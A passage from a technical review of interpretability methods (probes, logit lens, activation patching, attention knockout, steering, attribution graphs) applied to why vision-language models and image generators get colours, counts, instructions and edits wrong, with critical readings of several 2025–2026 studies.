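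*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. The study used the logit lens on the image tokens covering the object, measured at each layer how many competing words ranked below the right one, and trained a small classifier on these scores. Another probe tested whether the model had located the object. Attention was best at locating objects, with an AUROC of 1.00 in LLaVA-1.6 and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-VL. For recognising the right colour, it reached only 0.83 and 0.82, compared with 0.97 and 0.94 for the logit-lens scores.

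Probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also added noise to the object in the image to calculate a lower limit on the share of errors in which the evidence was encoded. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 15% of errors, and this rises to 60% after noise is added. If the probe also finds none in at least 60% of the errors where the evidence is truly missing, those errors can make up at most $0.15/0.60=25\%$ of the total, so the evidence is encoded in at least 75%. The actual lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

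The condition in that calculation may not hold. A model could encode "banana" without its colour, and "yellow" might still rank high because bananas are usually yellow. Noise over the banana would remove this clue along with the colour, so the probe would fail to find evidence more often in noisy images than when the colour is really missing, and the limit would be too high. For a blue banana, the same clue would favour the wrong answer. Veikherman and colleagues also increased attention to the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors with readable evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports their division of the errors, but most errors with readable evidence remained.

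A probe's failure to read a property is weaker evidence than its success. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, trained on too few examples, or used a linear probe for a colour that the model encodes in a more complicated way. A useful check is to run the same probe on successful runs. If it can't read green even when the chairs came out green, the probe is at fault. If it reads green in the successes but not in the failures, it becomes more likely that the model failed to encode the colour, though the failed runs may still hold it in a form the probe did not learn.

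## Text answers that ignore an instruction or an example

These methods are easiest to apply to text answers, because a researcher can compare the model's scores for two competing words at any layer. The four faults from the brown chair example could also explain why a model calls a blue banana yellow: the colour information is missing, it never reaches the answer, stored knowledge outweighs it, or the model words a correct answer badly.

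### The blue banana

The blue banana comes from Visual CounterFact, a dataset that *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced. Its makers collected web photographs of objects with a well-known colour, each on a white background, and then edited the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took their 493 pictures from this dataset. They conclude that the models encode the visible colour but that stored knowledge then outweighs it. Their results support the first claim much better than the second.

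The evidence that the models had the colour information comes mainly from linear probes, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained on seven of their ten models. About a tenth of the way through the layers, the probes had an AUROC between 0.865 and 1.000, and halfway through it was at least 0.987. The probes' confidence differed by at most 0.022 between cases where the model favoured the visible colour and cases where it favoured the usual one. So the failures probably did not start with missing colour information. However, the probes may have picked up traces of the editing instead of the colour. The researchers write that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

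They then asked what distinguishes the models that do well. Across the seven models, the share of pictures on which the visible colour won had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the logit gap, the final score of the visible colour minus that of the usual colour. The same share had a correlation of only 0.198 with the strength of the encoding, measured by how far apart the hidden states for the altered and normal pictures were.

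The 0.847 is less informative than it looks, because a success meant that the visible colour had the higher final score. If a model's gaps on four pictures are 3, 2, 1 and −1, its average gap is 1.25 and its success rate is 75%. Both numbers summarise the same scores, so the gap restates the outcome rather than explaining it. The 0.198 is also weak evidence, since it comes from seven models with distances ranging from 3.8 to 178.6. That range is probably due in part to some models having larger hidden states. Comparing successes with failures inside one model, as with the probes, avoids this difference in scale between models.

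Some of the 212 cases counted as failures for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 were probably not wrong answers. The model followed the picture in 57% of cases when judged by a comparison of final scores, but it gave the visible colour 83.6% of the time in a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures.

For activation patching, they ran nine of the models on 100 altered pictures each and copied in hidden states from a run on the normal picture. They did this at one layer, just before the point where the logit lens showed the visible colour overtaking the usual one. These are the shares of answers that changed from the visible colour to the usual one:

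| Tokens copied from the normal picture's run | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| Text tokens | 0–2% |
| Image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

The last row is a whole-layer patch, which reveals little about that layer. The rows above it show that the colour was still mainly in the image tokens at this depth and had not yet reached the last token. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, copying the image tokens changed 57% of the answers and copying everything changed 82%, so some text tokens probably held a second copy of the colour by then. Patching the last token at later layers can change the answer, as it did with the coloured squares, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that patching the last token doesn't work for vision-language models is too general.

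The bigger problem is that the donor run always contained a normal banana, so the patch could turn "blue" into "yellow" but not the reverse. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report no changes from the usual colour to the visible one in 900 patched runs and present this as confirmation that the effect runs one way, but the design made any other result very unlikely. Because the patch had nothing to change when a model had already answered "yellow", the experiment shows how models produce correct answers but doesn't test how they produce wrong ones.

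Their steering experiment comes closer to testing the wrong answers. They averaged the hidden states for altered pictures, subtracted the average for normal ones, and added the difference to every token. A second version adjusted selected features of a sparse autoencoder instead. In InternVL2, the second version corrected 14 of about 48 wrong answers and spoiled three right ones. It worked best at layer 3 of 32, well before the layers where the visible colour overtakes the usual one. Strengthening the visual signal fixed some errors, as we would expect if stored knowledge had outweighed the colour or if too little of the colour had reached the answer. The study makes the first fault, missing colour information, unlikely for large and obvious colours, but it does not separate the other two.

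### Instructions to use or ignore the image

Models also make the opposite mistake. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* used the same altered pictures and asked five models either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" When the picture showed a blue strawberry, the models often also answered "blue" to the second question. With a normal picture, they answered the second question correctly more than 91% of the time, so they had the knowledge to answer it.

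The study then kept only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, and used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry the difference between the two prompts. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. The table shows how often the models gave the usual colour when asked for it with an altered picture, and how many answers changed when the researchers set the output of the most influential heads to zero at the last token:

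| Model | Usual colour given, altered picture | Pictures kept, of 467 | Usual-colour answers changed | Visible-colour answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly reported the colour in the picture, whichever question they received. The heads therefore seem necessary for following the word "usually" but not for reporting the visible colour. General damage is unlikely to explain this, because it would have made the visible-colour answers worse too.

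Patching the whole state of the last token gave similar results. When the researchers copied it from the visible-colour run into the usual-colour run, half of the answers changed by layer 18 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and by layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT. When they copied it in the other direction, half of the answers changed only by layers 21 and 31, respectively. The usual colour seems to enter the answer later than the visible one.

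An attention map would have identified these heads in only some of the models. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads gave on average 0.19 to 0.24 more of their attention to the image when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, the heads attended to the image about equally for both questions, yet removing them changed at least as many answers. The effect of the PaliGemma heads came from a difference in the content they collected.

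Two controls suggest that the result isn't limited to these prompts and colours. When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied the picture, they found a set of heads that overlapped with the first, and removing them changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the visible-colour answers. On a second set of odd pictures, such as a snowman in a desert, removing the heads changed 38.1–59.3% of the answers based on general knowledge and 3.7–14.3% of the answers based on the picture. That set had only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model.

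The study's main limit is how it selected pictures. For the smallest Qwen model, it kept 73 of 467, and the 394 it dropped include every case in which the model ignored the word "usually". The natural guess is that the heads were too weak in those cases and the picture outweighed the instruction, which would be the third fault. Copying the output of these heads from a successful run into a failed one would test that guess.

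*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured how often an explicit instruction has any effect. Its benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 pictures that contradict general knowledge about surroundings, colours, counts, sizes or weights. Six models received each question twice, once told to consider only the image and once told to ignore it. An example counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the other candidate both times. Accuracy averaged 14.7%.

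That is lower than the 25% a model would get by tossing a coin each time. The reason becomes clear from the separate scores. The models preferred the right answer 45.7% of the time when they had to follow the image and 68.9% of the time when they had to ignore it. Subtracting the 14.7% that were right both times gives the following approximate shares:

| What the model preferred | Share of examples |
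|---|---|
| The right answer under both instructions | 14.7% |
| The answer from general knowledge both times | 54.2% |
| The answer from the image both times | 31.0% |
| The wrong answer under both instructions | 0.1% |

The instruction therefore did not change which answer the model preferred in about 85% of the examples. This also fits the two studies of strawberries and bananas, one of which found too much reliance on stored knowledge and the other too much reliance on the picture. Which problem is more common depends on the model and the property. The models in WhatIfVis relied more on the image for colour and size, and more on general knowledge for counts, weights and surroundings.

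Li and colleagues checked whether the models had encoded the relevant property by redrawing the picture from the final layer's image tokens. They trained the drawing part only on ordinary photographs, so that it could not learn to add extra legs to an animal. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. They found the altered number in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases, although the three models tested had answered almost none of the questions about legs correctly. For colours, the figure was 94% to 98% of 50 pictures. This is strong evidence against the first fault, but it doesn't show that the information reached the answer, because no layer comes after the final one to read its image tokens.

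Fine-tuning raised the average score from 14.7% to 52.7%. The training examples were all about surroundings and similar properties, but the models also improved on colour, to nearly 80%, and much less on counts and weights. Patching the fine-tuned models showed that the choice between image and knowledge took place in a narrow band of layers, at most 12 layers wide. Li and colleagues then learned a direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) at the last layer of that band and used it in the original models, without any instruction in the prompt. They replaced the last token's component along $u$ with a constant $c$:

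$$h' = h-(h\cdot u)\,u + c\,u$$

With $c=0$, the formula is the erasure test for probes. One nonzero value of $c$ pushes the model towards the image and another pushes it towards general knowledge. This steering raised the score to 37.7%, while steering in a random direction at the same layers lowered it to 5.9%. The original models could therefore often produce either answer, so for many of these examples the evidence supports a fault in how the written instruction affects the choice between them.

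Even when the direction pushed the models towards the image, they preferred its answer only 54.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues replaced the picture with a sentence stating the same fact, the original models followed it 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the picture. They were equally good at ignoring the picture and the sentence. The gap between pictures and sentences was largest for counts, where the models satisfied both instructions in 2.8% of examples with pictures and 60.4% with sentences. The models had to count to get the number from a picture but could read it directly from a sentence, so some of the count errors may come from failing to work out the number, even though the hidden states represent all the legs.

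### Rules that the examples define

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. The instruction is implicit, and a model ignores it by applying the wrong rule. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) used pictures in which one object differs from the others in colour and another differs in shape. The answers to four example pictures show whether the task is to name the odd colour or the odd shape. Without examples, a model can't tell which task is meant, and accuracy was between 39% and 50%. With four examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 88.4% when the prompt described the objects in words but only 63.6% when it showed them in pictures.

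Wang and Li then examined the attention from each example's answer to that example's picture. In the middle layers, it peaked on the correct odd object, whether or not the model answered the new question correctly. They conclude that the models infer the rule from the examples but fail to transfer it to the new picture. The last token's attention partly supports this, because it was weak on the examples in the middle layers and became strong only in later layers, where the attention from the answers to the objects was less focused.

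The first step of this argument is weaker than the second. If an example's answer is "green", its token may attend to the green object simply because the word matches the colour. That doesn't show that the model identified green as the odd colour, or colour as the subject of the task. The attention peak only makes it unlikely that the model attended to the wrong part of the examples.

Wang and Li's interventions only partly settle what causes these errors. When they replaced attention to the image tokens with equal weights, accuracy on the task fell from 69.1% to 45.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the level without examples. It fell to zero for the largest Gemma model, which suggests that the change had broken that model. The change probably also stopped the models from finding the odd object in the new picture, so the drop doesn't show that attention to the examples in particular is necessary.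 Wang and Li also strengthened the last token's attention in late layers to the parts of the examples that had mattered. Accuracy rose by at most about 1.1 percentage points on any of the four datasets, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about three more of this task's 290 questions correctly. If a failure to carry the rule to the last token caused most of the errors, and if this was the right way to repair it, the gain should have been larger. The second fault is therefore a plausible explanation for these errors, but it has little causal support so far.

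Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinICL*, tested more rules with a cleaner comparison. Each of their 38 tasks applies a hidden rule to a row of shapes, such as naming the second shape or reversing the order. They presented each problem twice, once with the names of the shapes and once with a picture, and used text answers both times. With 16 examples, six open models scored 12 to 29 percentage points lower on the pictures.

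To find the cause, they changed the prompts for two models on five tasks with large gaps. In some prompts they stated the rule outright. In others they left the rule hidden and added three kinds of help one after another: a hint that the examples share a rule, the model's own thinking mode, and captions that name the shapes in each picture. These are the average accuracies:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4, words | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, words | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pictures |
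|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated, no examples | 100.0% | 81.0% | 97.6% | 45.4% |
| Rule stated, 16 examples without answers | 100.0% | 65.8% | 97.0% | 54.6% |
| Rule stated, 16 examples with answers | 100.0% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
| 16 examples only | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |
| Examples and hint | 84.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Examples, hint and thinking | 100.0% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
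| Examples, hint, thinking and captions | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

Both models did worse with pictures than with words even in the first row, where they had no rule to work out. The third and fourth rows use the same examples but differ in whether the rule is hidden. Hiding it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 32.2 points with words and 33.8 with pictures, and Qwen's by 33.0 and 32.2. Inferring the rule was therefore about equally hard in both forms on average, though this varied from task to task. Carrying out the task, including recognising the shapes and keeping them in order, was harder with pictures.

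The two models also needed different help. GPT-5.4 did almost perfectly on pictures once it had the hint and could think, so its main difficulty was finding the rule and applying it. Qwen stayed at 61.8% until captions supplied the shapes, which suggests that it failed to get the shapes out of the picture in a form it could use. The image tokens may have lacked the shapes, or they may have held them without the text tokens receiving them. A caption would repair both faults, so it can't show which one occurred. The order in which Xue and colleagues added the help also matters, because the hint and the thinking mode each lowered Qwen's accuracy on pictures when used alone.

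### Teaching material and retrieved documents

Real instructions often come in a manual or a set of rules. In each of the 102 tasks in *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains teaching material, such as the changed rules of a board game or the pages of an assembly manual, and the model must apply it to a new case. A language model checked each answer against a list of requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The best model tested, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode, solved 26.5% of the tasks.

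For 24 tasks that they could translate into text, they removed or replaced parts of the prompt and tested the same model again:

| Prompt | Tasks solved | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5% | 79.3% |
| Teaching material removed | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Original, with the new case also described in text | 62.5% | 85.0% |
| Original, with the case and the teaching material also in text | 75.0% | 89.3% |
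| Text only | 75.0% | 87.1% |

The fall from 37.5% to zero shows that the model's successes depended on the teaching material, but the other rows are more useful for explaining its failures. The score is zero partly because Chen and colleagues tested their synthetic tasks without the teaching material and revised or dropped those that a model could still solve. Describing the new case in text raised the number of solved tasks from nine to 15, so the model had probably misread the picture of the case in about six tasks. Text versions of the teaching material added three more. The last six remained unsolved with everything in text, so vision can't be the only problem, which points to the reasoning or the wording of the answer.

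Those 24 tasks did not include manuals, where finding the right page is an added difficulty. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the relevant page number on a set of assembly tasks. This raised the share of requirements met from 59.0% to 70.5%, but the model still solved none of the tasks completely.

Chen and colleagues also had a model sort the failed answers by cause: misreading the visual evidence, finding the wrong place in the teaching material, reasoning wrongly from it, or leaving something out of the answer. The mix of causes varied with the kind of task. For GPT-5.4 with thinking, 32.0% of the failures on procedures such as assembly involved finding the wrong place, compared with none in the other two task categories. When the model had to infer a hidden pattern from examples, 60.0% of the failures involved wrong reasoning. The labels are based on the written answers, so "misreading"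 may include both colours the model never encoded and colours it encoded but didn't use in the answer.

Adding text to the prompt can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents from a search to the prompt, which usually improves accuracy overall. In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) found cases in which a model answered a question about an image correctly on its own but wrongly after they added an accurate document. Such cases, which they call recorruption, were a small part of the total. Some answers would probably change with any added text, so the number of flips needs to be compared with the number caused by an unrelated document of the same length.

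Jung and Wang explain these flips by the attention of the last prompt token. They measured its total weight on the image tokens and how sharply it focused on some of them:

$$S=1-\frac{H}{\log n}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the attention map over the image, and $n$ is the number of image tokens. If 10 of 100 tokens share all the image weight equally, $S$ is 0.5, and if all 100 share it equally, $S$ is 0. Adding a document lowered both the total image weight and the sharpness $S$. A document that adds many tokens should lower the total, but it doesn't necessarily lower the sharpness.

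However, neither measure differed significantly between the answers that went wrong and those that stayed right. Jung and Wang infer that the document keeps the model from seeing the image in every case, and that many right answers are lucky. If attention to the image falls equally in both groups, the simpler reading is that something else explains the errors. The image's content may also have reached the last token through relay tokens.

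The evidence about the document itself is better. The answers shared more wording with the end of the document than with its beginning or middle, and accuracy was highest when the relevant information appeared only in the last fifth. This suggests the models tended to copy from the end. But documents with the key facts at the end may differ in other ways, such as ending with a clear summary. Moving the same sentence to different places in one document would test the effect of position directly.

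The third of the four faults, in which text in the prompt outweighs the picture, fits these results best. The same model gave the right answer without the document, which shows that it could read the image well enough. The attention measurements add little to this evidence.

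## Generated images that take a property from a reference image

Someone has to look at the finished picture to judge whether an image generator made the chair green, because the generator has no pair of competing words whose scores a researcher could compare at each layer. Requests such as "draw a chair in this color" partly make up for this. The words never name the color, so it has to come from the reference image, and a researcher can look for the route it took through the model.

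Ge and colleagues wrote all 2,875 of their tasks this way. Besides the 320 colour requests, 900 tasks ask for a subject such as "the capybara in this image" in a new situation. Half of these use a cartoon as the reference and half use a photograph of a similar subject, so the property to trace is the cartoon style. Another 140 tasks put a photographed person in a new setting, and the property to trace is the person's identity. The remaining 1,515 add an object to a photographed scene or remove one, with instructions such as "add a traffic cone" that don't describe the scene. They used FLUX.2 klein 9B, which has 32 blocks and generates an image in four denoising steps.

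### Three interventions on the text tokens

T2I (text-to-image) Lens turns the hidden states of the text tokens into a picture. Ge and colleagues ran an edit and saved the text tokens' states after one block. They then generated a second picture with no reference image and an empty prompt, putting the saved states where the prompt's would normally go. Any trace of the reference in the second picture must have come through those states. Like the logit lens, this shows what the states contain but not whether the model uses it.

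To test use, they applied attention knockout at every layer, stopping either the text tokens or the noise tokens from attending to the reference. They also patched states between two edits that had the same instruction but different reference images. The two edits started from different noise, so a shared noise pattern could not explain a resemblance. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged every picture. The table gives the percentage of cases with each result:

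| Test | Result counted | Colour | Style | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I Lens | Property visible | 100.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Text can't read the reference | Property lost | 86.2 | 97.3 | 45.6 |
| New picture can't read the reference | Property lost | 13.4 | 16.4 | 76.7 |
| All text states copied | Donor's property appears | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Only padding states copied | Donor's property appears | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
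| Only instruction-word states copied | Donor's property appears | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The lens results for colour and style are not strictly comparable, because Ge and colleagues changed the procedure for colour. The standard one left only a faint tint, so they put the states back at the block they came from and generated the picture in a single step, which made the colour much clearer. In the scene tasks, the decoded picture showed something from the reference in 76.8% of additions and 69.0% of removals. This is a loose measure, because the judge accepted any resemblance in colour, texture or layout.

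The knockout results suggest that colour and style reach the generated image mainly through the text tokens, while identity depends more on the direct route from the reference image to the noise tokens. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because the same two cuts have opposite effects on colours and faces.

Ge and colleagues conclude that identity skips the text tokens entirely, but the 45.6% doesn't fit this well, possibly because the text tokens carry general traits that help keep a person recognisable. For example, when the reference showed an Asian man, the lens picture showed a different Asian man. The identity percentages are consistent with a total of 90 judged pictures, not all 140 tasks, so each has a margin of error of about ten points.

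The questions put to the judge could also have shifted the knockout results. The judge had to say whether the property was lost after the cut to the text tokens, but whether it was still there after the other cut. A judge with a slight tendency to say yes would overstate the loss from the first cut and understate the loss from the second. The question about colour also included the hypothesis that colour depended on the text route. Such a bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 73 points for colour, but it might account for part of the 45.6%.

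Patching gives the most convincing evidence for colour, because the recipient run still had its own reference image. If that image was blue and the donor's was red, the noise tokens could still attend to the blue field. But the generated image was closer to the donor's colour in 92.0% of 448 pairs. The near-zero result for identity is weaker evidence, since the noise tokens may have kept attending to the face in the recipient's reference image.

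### Padding tokens

FLUX.2 takes a text sequence of a standard length and fills the unused positions with padding tokens, which correspond to no word in the request. The last two rows of the table show that these tokens carry nearly all of the transferable colour and style. When Ge and colleagues decoded only the padding with T2I Lens, the pictures showed the reference scene, sometimes without the requested object. When they decoded only the instruction's words, the pictures showed the object but none of the scene.

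The knockout results were less clear-cut. Blocking only the padding from reading the reference destroyed the colour in 70.0% of cases and the style in 62.9%. Blocking only the instruction's words from reading it destroyed the colour in 5.0% and the style in 27.6%. Some of the style may travel through the words, or the model may use them instead when the padding is blocked, as Ge and colleagues suggest.

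An attention map for "draw a chair in this color" that shows one panel per word leaves out the tokens that carry the colour. If the panel for "color" showed little attention to the reference, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had not used the reference's colour. FLUX.1, an earlier model in the same family, pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so a map of this six-word request would omit about 500 of them.

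Other generators also use tokens without meaning. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that individual padding tokens attend to distinct regions of the image even without a prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, whose text encoder wraps the prompt in chat markers. Five of these template tokens remain at the end of the text. On 553 short prompts, they received 19% of the image tokens' attention on average, compared with 4.6% for all the words of the prompt.

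The five template tokens look like typical attention sinks, and swapping in another prompt's template tokens at the start hardly affected the object. But when Li and colleagues cut off the template tokens' attention to the developing image in the first two blocks, the apple in their example disappeared. Cutting off attention to the prompt instead left the apple largely intact. They conclude that the object's identity passes from the words into the image tokens, then into the template tokens, which later blocks use. However, the image tokens attend so heavily to these five tokens that putting the five in an abnormal state might ruin the picture whatever information they carry.

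Another of their experiments shows how attention to words can mislead. They copied attention heads from a run for "A banana" into a run for "An apple". This did not produce a banana when they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words. When they started with the heads that attended least to those words, a banana appeared after they had copied only about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

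### What average attention suggests about the routes

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, measured attention in FLUX.1 Kontext to find how unsafe content gets from a reference image into an edit. They averaged attention weights between token groups over blocks and ten prompts. Attention from the generated image to the reference was dominant for most denoising steps, and attention to the text was much lower, so they concluded that the text plays a minor role.

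Cutting the direct route in FLUX.2 removed the colour in only 13.4% of cases, although from such a plot one would expect the cut to destroy most of what an edit takes from its reference. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the models differ. The averages may also reflect layout, texture and faces, which make up much of what an edit copies and can't be separated from colour in an average weight.

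Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, intervened on the direct route in FLUX.1 Kontext. They either removed the noise tokens' attention to the reference and rescaled the rest, as in a knockout, or put all the attention weight on the reference. They made these changes in the early double-stream blocks, extending them to progressively more blocks.

Without attention to the reference, the model still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. With all attention on the reference, it increasingly copied the reference and stopped editing, and a plain black reference gave a black picture. An automatic score on ten photographs showed the same pattern. The later blocks could still access the reference in both conditions, so the first result doesn't show that the model can edit without it. But the second result shows that too much attention to the reference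 can also make an edit fail. For the chair request, that failure would look like a plain green field with no chair.

### Locating a failed edit

Ge and colleagues traced how a property reaches the picture when editing works. They did not diagnose failed edits, but their methods suggest how to do it. Suppose FLUX.2 draws a brown chair from a green reference. A researcher could decode the text tokens of the failed run with T2I Lens, and then copy in the padding states of a successful green edit with the same instruction:

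| T2I Lens on the failed run | After patching the padding | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No green | Chair turns green | Green never reached the text tokens |
| Green | Chair turns green | Green was present but too weak to win |
| Green | Chair stays brown | A strong competitor, or a fault in the drawing |
| No green | Chair stays brown | More than one fault, or a route outside the text tokens |

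The first row doesn't settle whether the reference tokens encoded green. A probe on those tokens would help, as would a rerun with the same noise and a different reference colour. If the chair changes colour in the rerun but stays brown in the original, the model can read the reference and the problem is specific to green. For an identity failure, the researcher should test the direct route instead, since the text tokens would probably show nothing even in a successful edit.

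This procedure depends on the model. In Qwen-Image-Edit, the text encoder receives the reference image as well as the instruction, so the text tokens contain information about the image from the start. Finding green in them would be weak evidence that attention inside the generator had carried it there. Ge and colleagues tested only FLUX.2, and their remaining failures, such as the 8% of colour patches that did not work, suggest that the model has backup routes, so a single negative result would not rule out the text tokens as the cause.

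### When the text side has the requirement

The third row of the table doesn't show whether a competitor outweighed the colour or the drawing went wrong. Tracing individual features can help determine which happened. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features in FLUX.1 schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four denoising steps. The requests contained no reference image, but many asked for something, such as a white stop sign, that conflicts with a strong tendency of the model.

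They trained a network called a transcoder to imitate each feed-forward step in the first 16 blocks, with separate transcoders for text and image tokens. A transcoder does this with 49,152 features, of which only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as red regions. They then held the attention weights of one run fixed and calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one:

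$$A_i = z_i\,(g\cdot f_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $f_i$ is the direction it adds to the hidden state, and $g$ is how strongly the later feature responds to changes in that state, after the model's scaling. With made-up numbers, a feature that responds to "stop sign" might contribute $3\times0.5=1.5$ to the image feature for red, and a feature for "white" might contribute $2\times(-0.4)=-0.8$. The total is positive, so the sign comes out red. The network of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

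A graph is a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it by changing features and generating the picture again. For ten of these experiments, annotators compared the pictures from before and after the change without knowing what the change was. Three annotators rated five of the experiments, and one annotator rated the other five.

For the prompt "a room without a cat", the model usually drew a cat. Mazur and colleagues found a text-side feature that responded to "empty" and "without", and concluded that the text side represents the negation but the image side does not reflect it. Amplifying this feature and related ones gave a room without a cat in 10 of 80 pictures, compared with 7 of 80 when they were unamplified. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80.

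The experiment shows that the emptiness features have little influence on the picture. It is weaker evidence that the text side correctly represents a room with no cat, since a feature that responds to the word "without" does not necessarily connect it to the cat. The success of suppressing "cat" also doesn't show that the negation was present but outweighed, because suppressing cat features removed cats even when the prompt simply asked for one. This happened in 72.2% of 36 pictures when the suppression was applied in the first two denoising steps and in none when it was applied in the last two, so a researcher has to look for the cause of such an error early in the process.

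In the other example, the model is asked for a bicycle with square wheels but draws round ones. A text feature for roundness became much weaker when the prompt said "square", yet the wheels stayed round. Suppressing that feature further had no effect, and amplifying image-side features for angular shapes added square outlines around round wheels. Mazur and colleagues again interpret this as a failure to pass information from text to image. The model may also be bad at drawing square wheels; *UReason* shows how often unified models draw a wrong picture from a correct plan. The blind ratings did not include this example.

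The tests with colours give better evidence that one signal outweighed another. They used eight prompts, such as a white stop sign and a blue pomegranate, with 30 starting noises each. Suppressing a feature here meant multiplying its activity by −80, which turns its contribution into a strong push the other way. These are the percentages of pictures in each condition:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
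|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Image feature for red | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus three that often occur with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| The same, plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

A push away from red doesn't specify white or blue, but the requested colour usually appeared. The model must therefore have had that colour available, and the association with red must have overridden it. This is the test needed for the third fault, and it leaves the request unchanged.

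The advantage of choosing features from the graph is less certain. The difference in requested colours between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The annotator found that the graph's set destroyed fewer objects, but an AI rater found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. One prompt, a blue strawberry, accounts for 30 of the roughly 33 objects the graph's set destroyed. Redness may be part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing everything associated with it removes the fruit as well.

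The AI rater agreed with the human annotator on 88% of the colour judgements, but on only 49% in an experiment about whether an object still looked like a baseball bat. This gives some idea of how far to trust the judge in Ge and colleagues' study, although that judge was a different model. Simple questions about colour are probably safe to leave to such a judge, but asking it whether a face is still the same person seems riskier.

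The graphs are incomplete. For image-side targets, the identified features explained 46% of the target's activity on average, and another 30% came from approximation errors. The graphs also leave out FLUX.1's 38 single-stream blocks. Mazur and colleagues found their examples by exploring about 150 graphs, so the examples don't show how often a graph leads to a useful repair.

### Searching for the responsible layers

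Finding which layers put a property from the text tokens into the picture takes a separate test. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) searched for the layers that determine the words written in a picture, for example on a sign. They generated pictures from two prompts that differed only in the word to write. While generating one picture, they replaced the text keys and values of one attention layer with those from the other prompt, then used a text-recognition program to check which word appeared.

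| Model | Responsible layers | Attention layers tested | Share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 3 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1 | 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 | 24 | 0.23% |

They also inserted a prompt with a different word and a different scene into these layers. The generated image contained the word from the inserted prompt, but its background stayed close to the original, so these layers seem to specialise in the text that appears in the image.

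The claim that under 1% of the parameters are responsible needs some qualification. In Stable Diffusion 3, pictures normally scored 0.544 for matching their own word, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.231 for matching the other prompt's word. After patching, the score for the old word fell to 0.266, and the score for the new word rose only to 0.333. Patching the layer therefore disrupted the old word but did not produce the new one as well as usual. The result shows where the choice of word mostly enters the picture, but the ability to draw legible letters may depend on much more of the model.

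Other properties are spread across more blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, ranked blocks by the length of the value-weighted contributions that a phrase such as "the Batman" made to the image tokens. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral version of the prompt, such as "a character", and checked whether Batman disappeared. In FLUX, removing copyrighted characters, places and celebrities took fewer blocks than removing animals. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks removed about 80% of the artistic styles, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12. So finding that a few blocks control written words is no reason to expect the same for colour.

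Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the hidden states of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, such as what colour a door will be. They could then estimate how much each of 1,375 components of the diffusion model, mostly attention heads and feed-forward steps, contributed to an answer, because gradients can pass through the language model.

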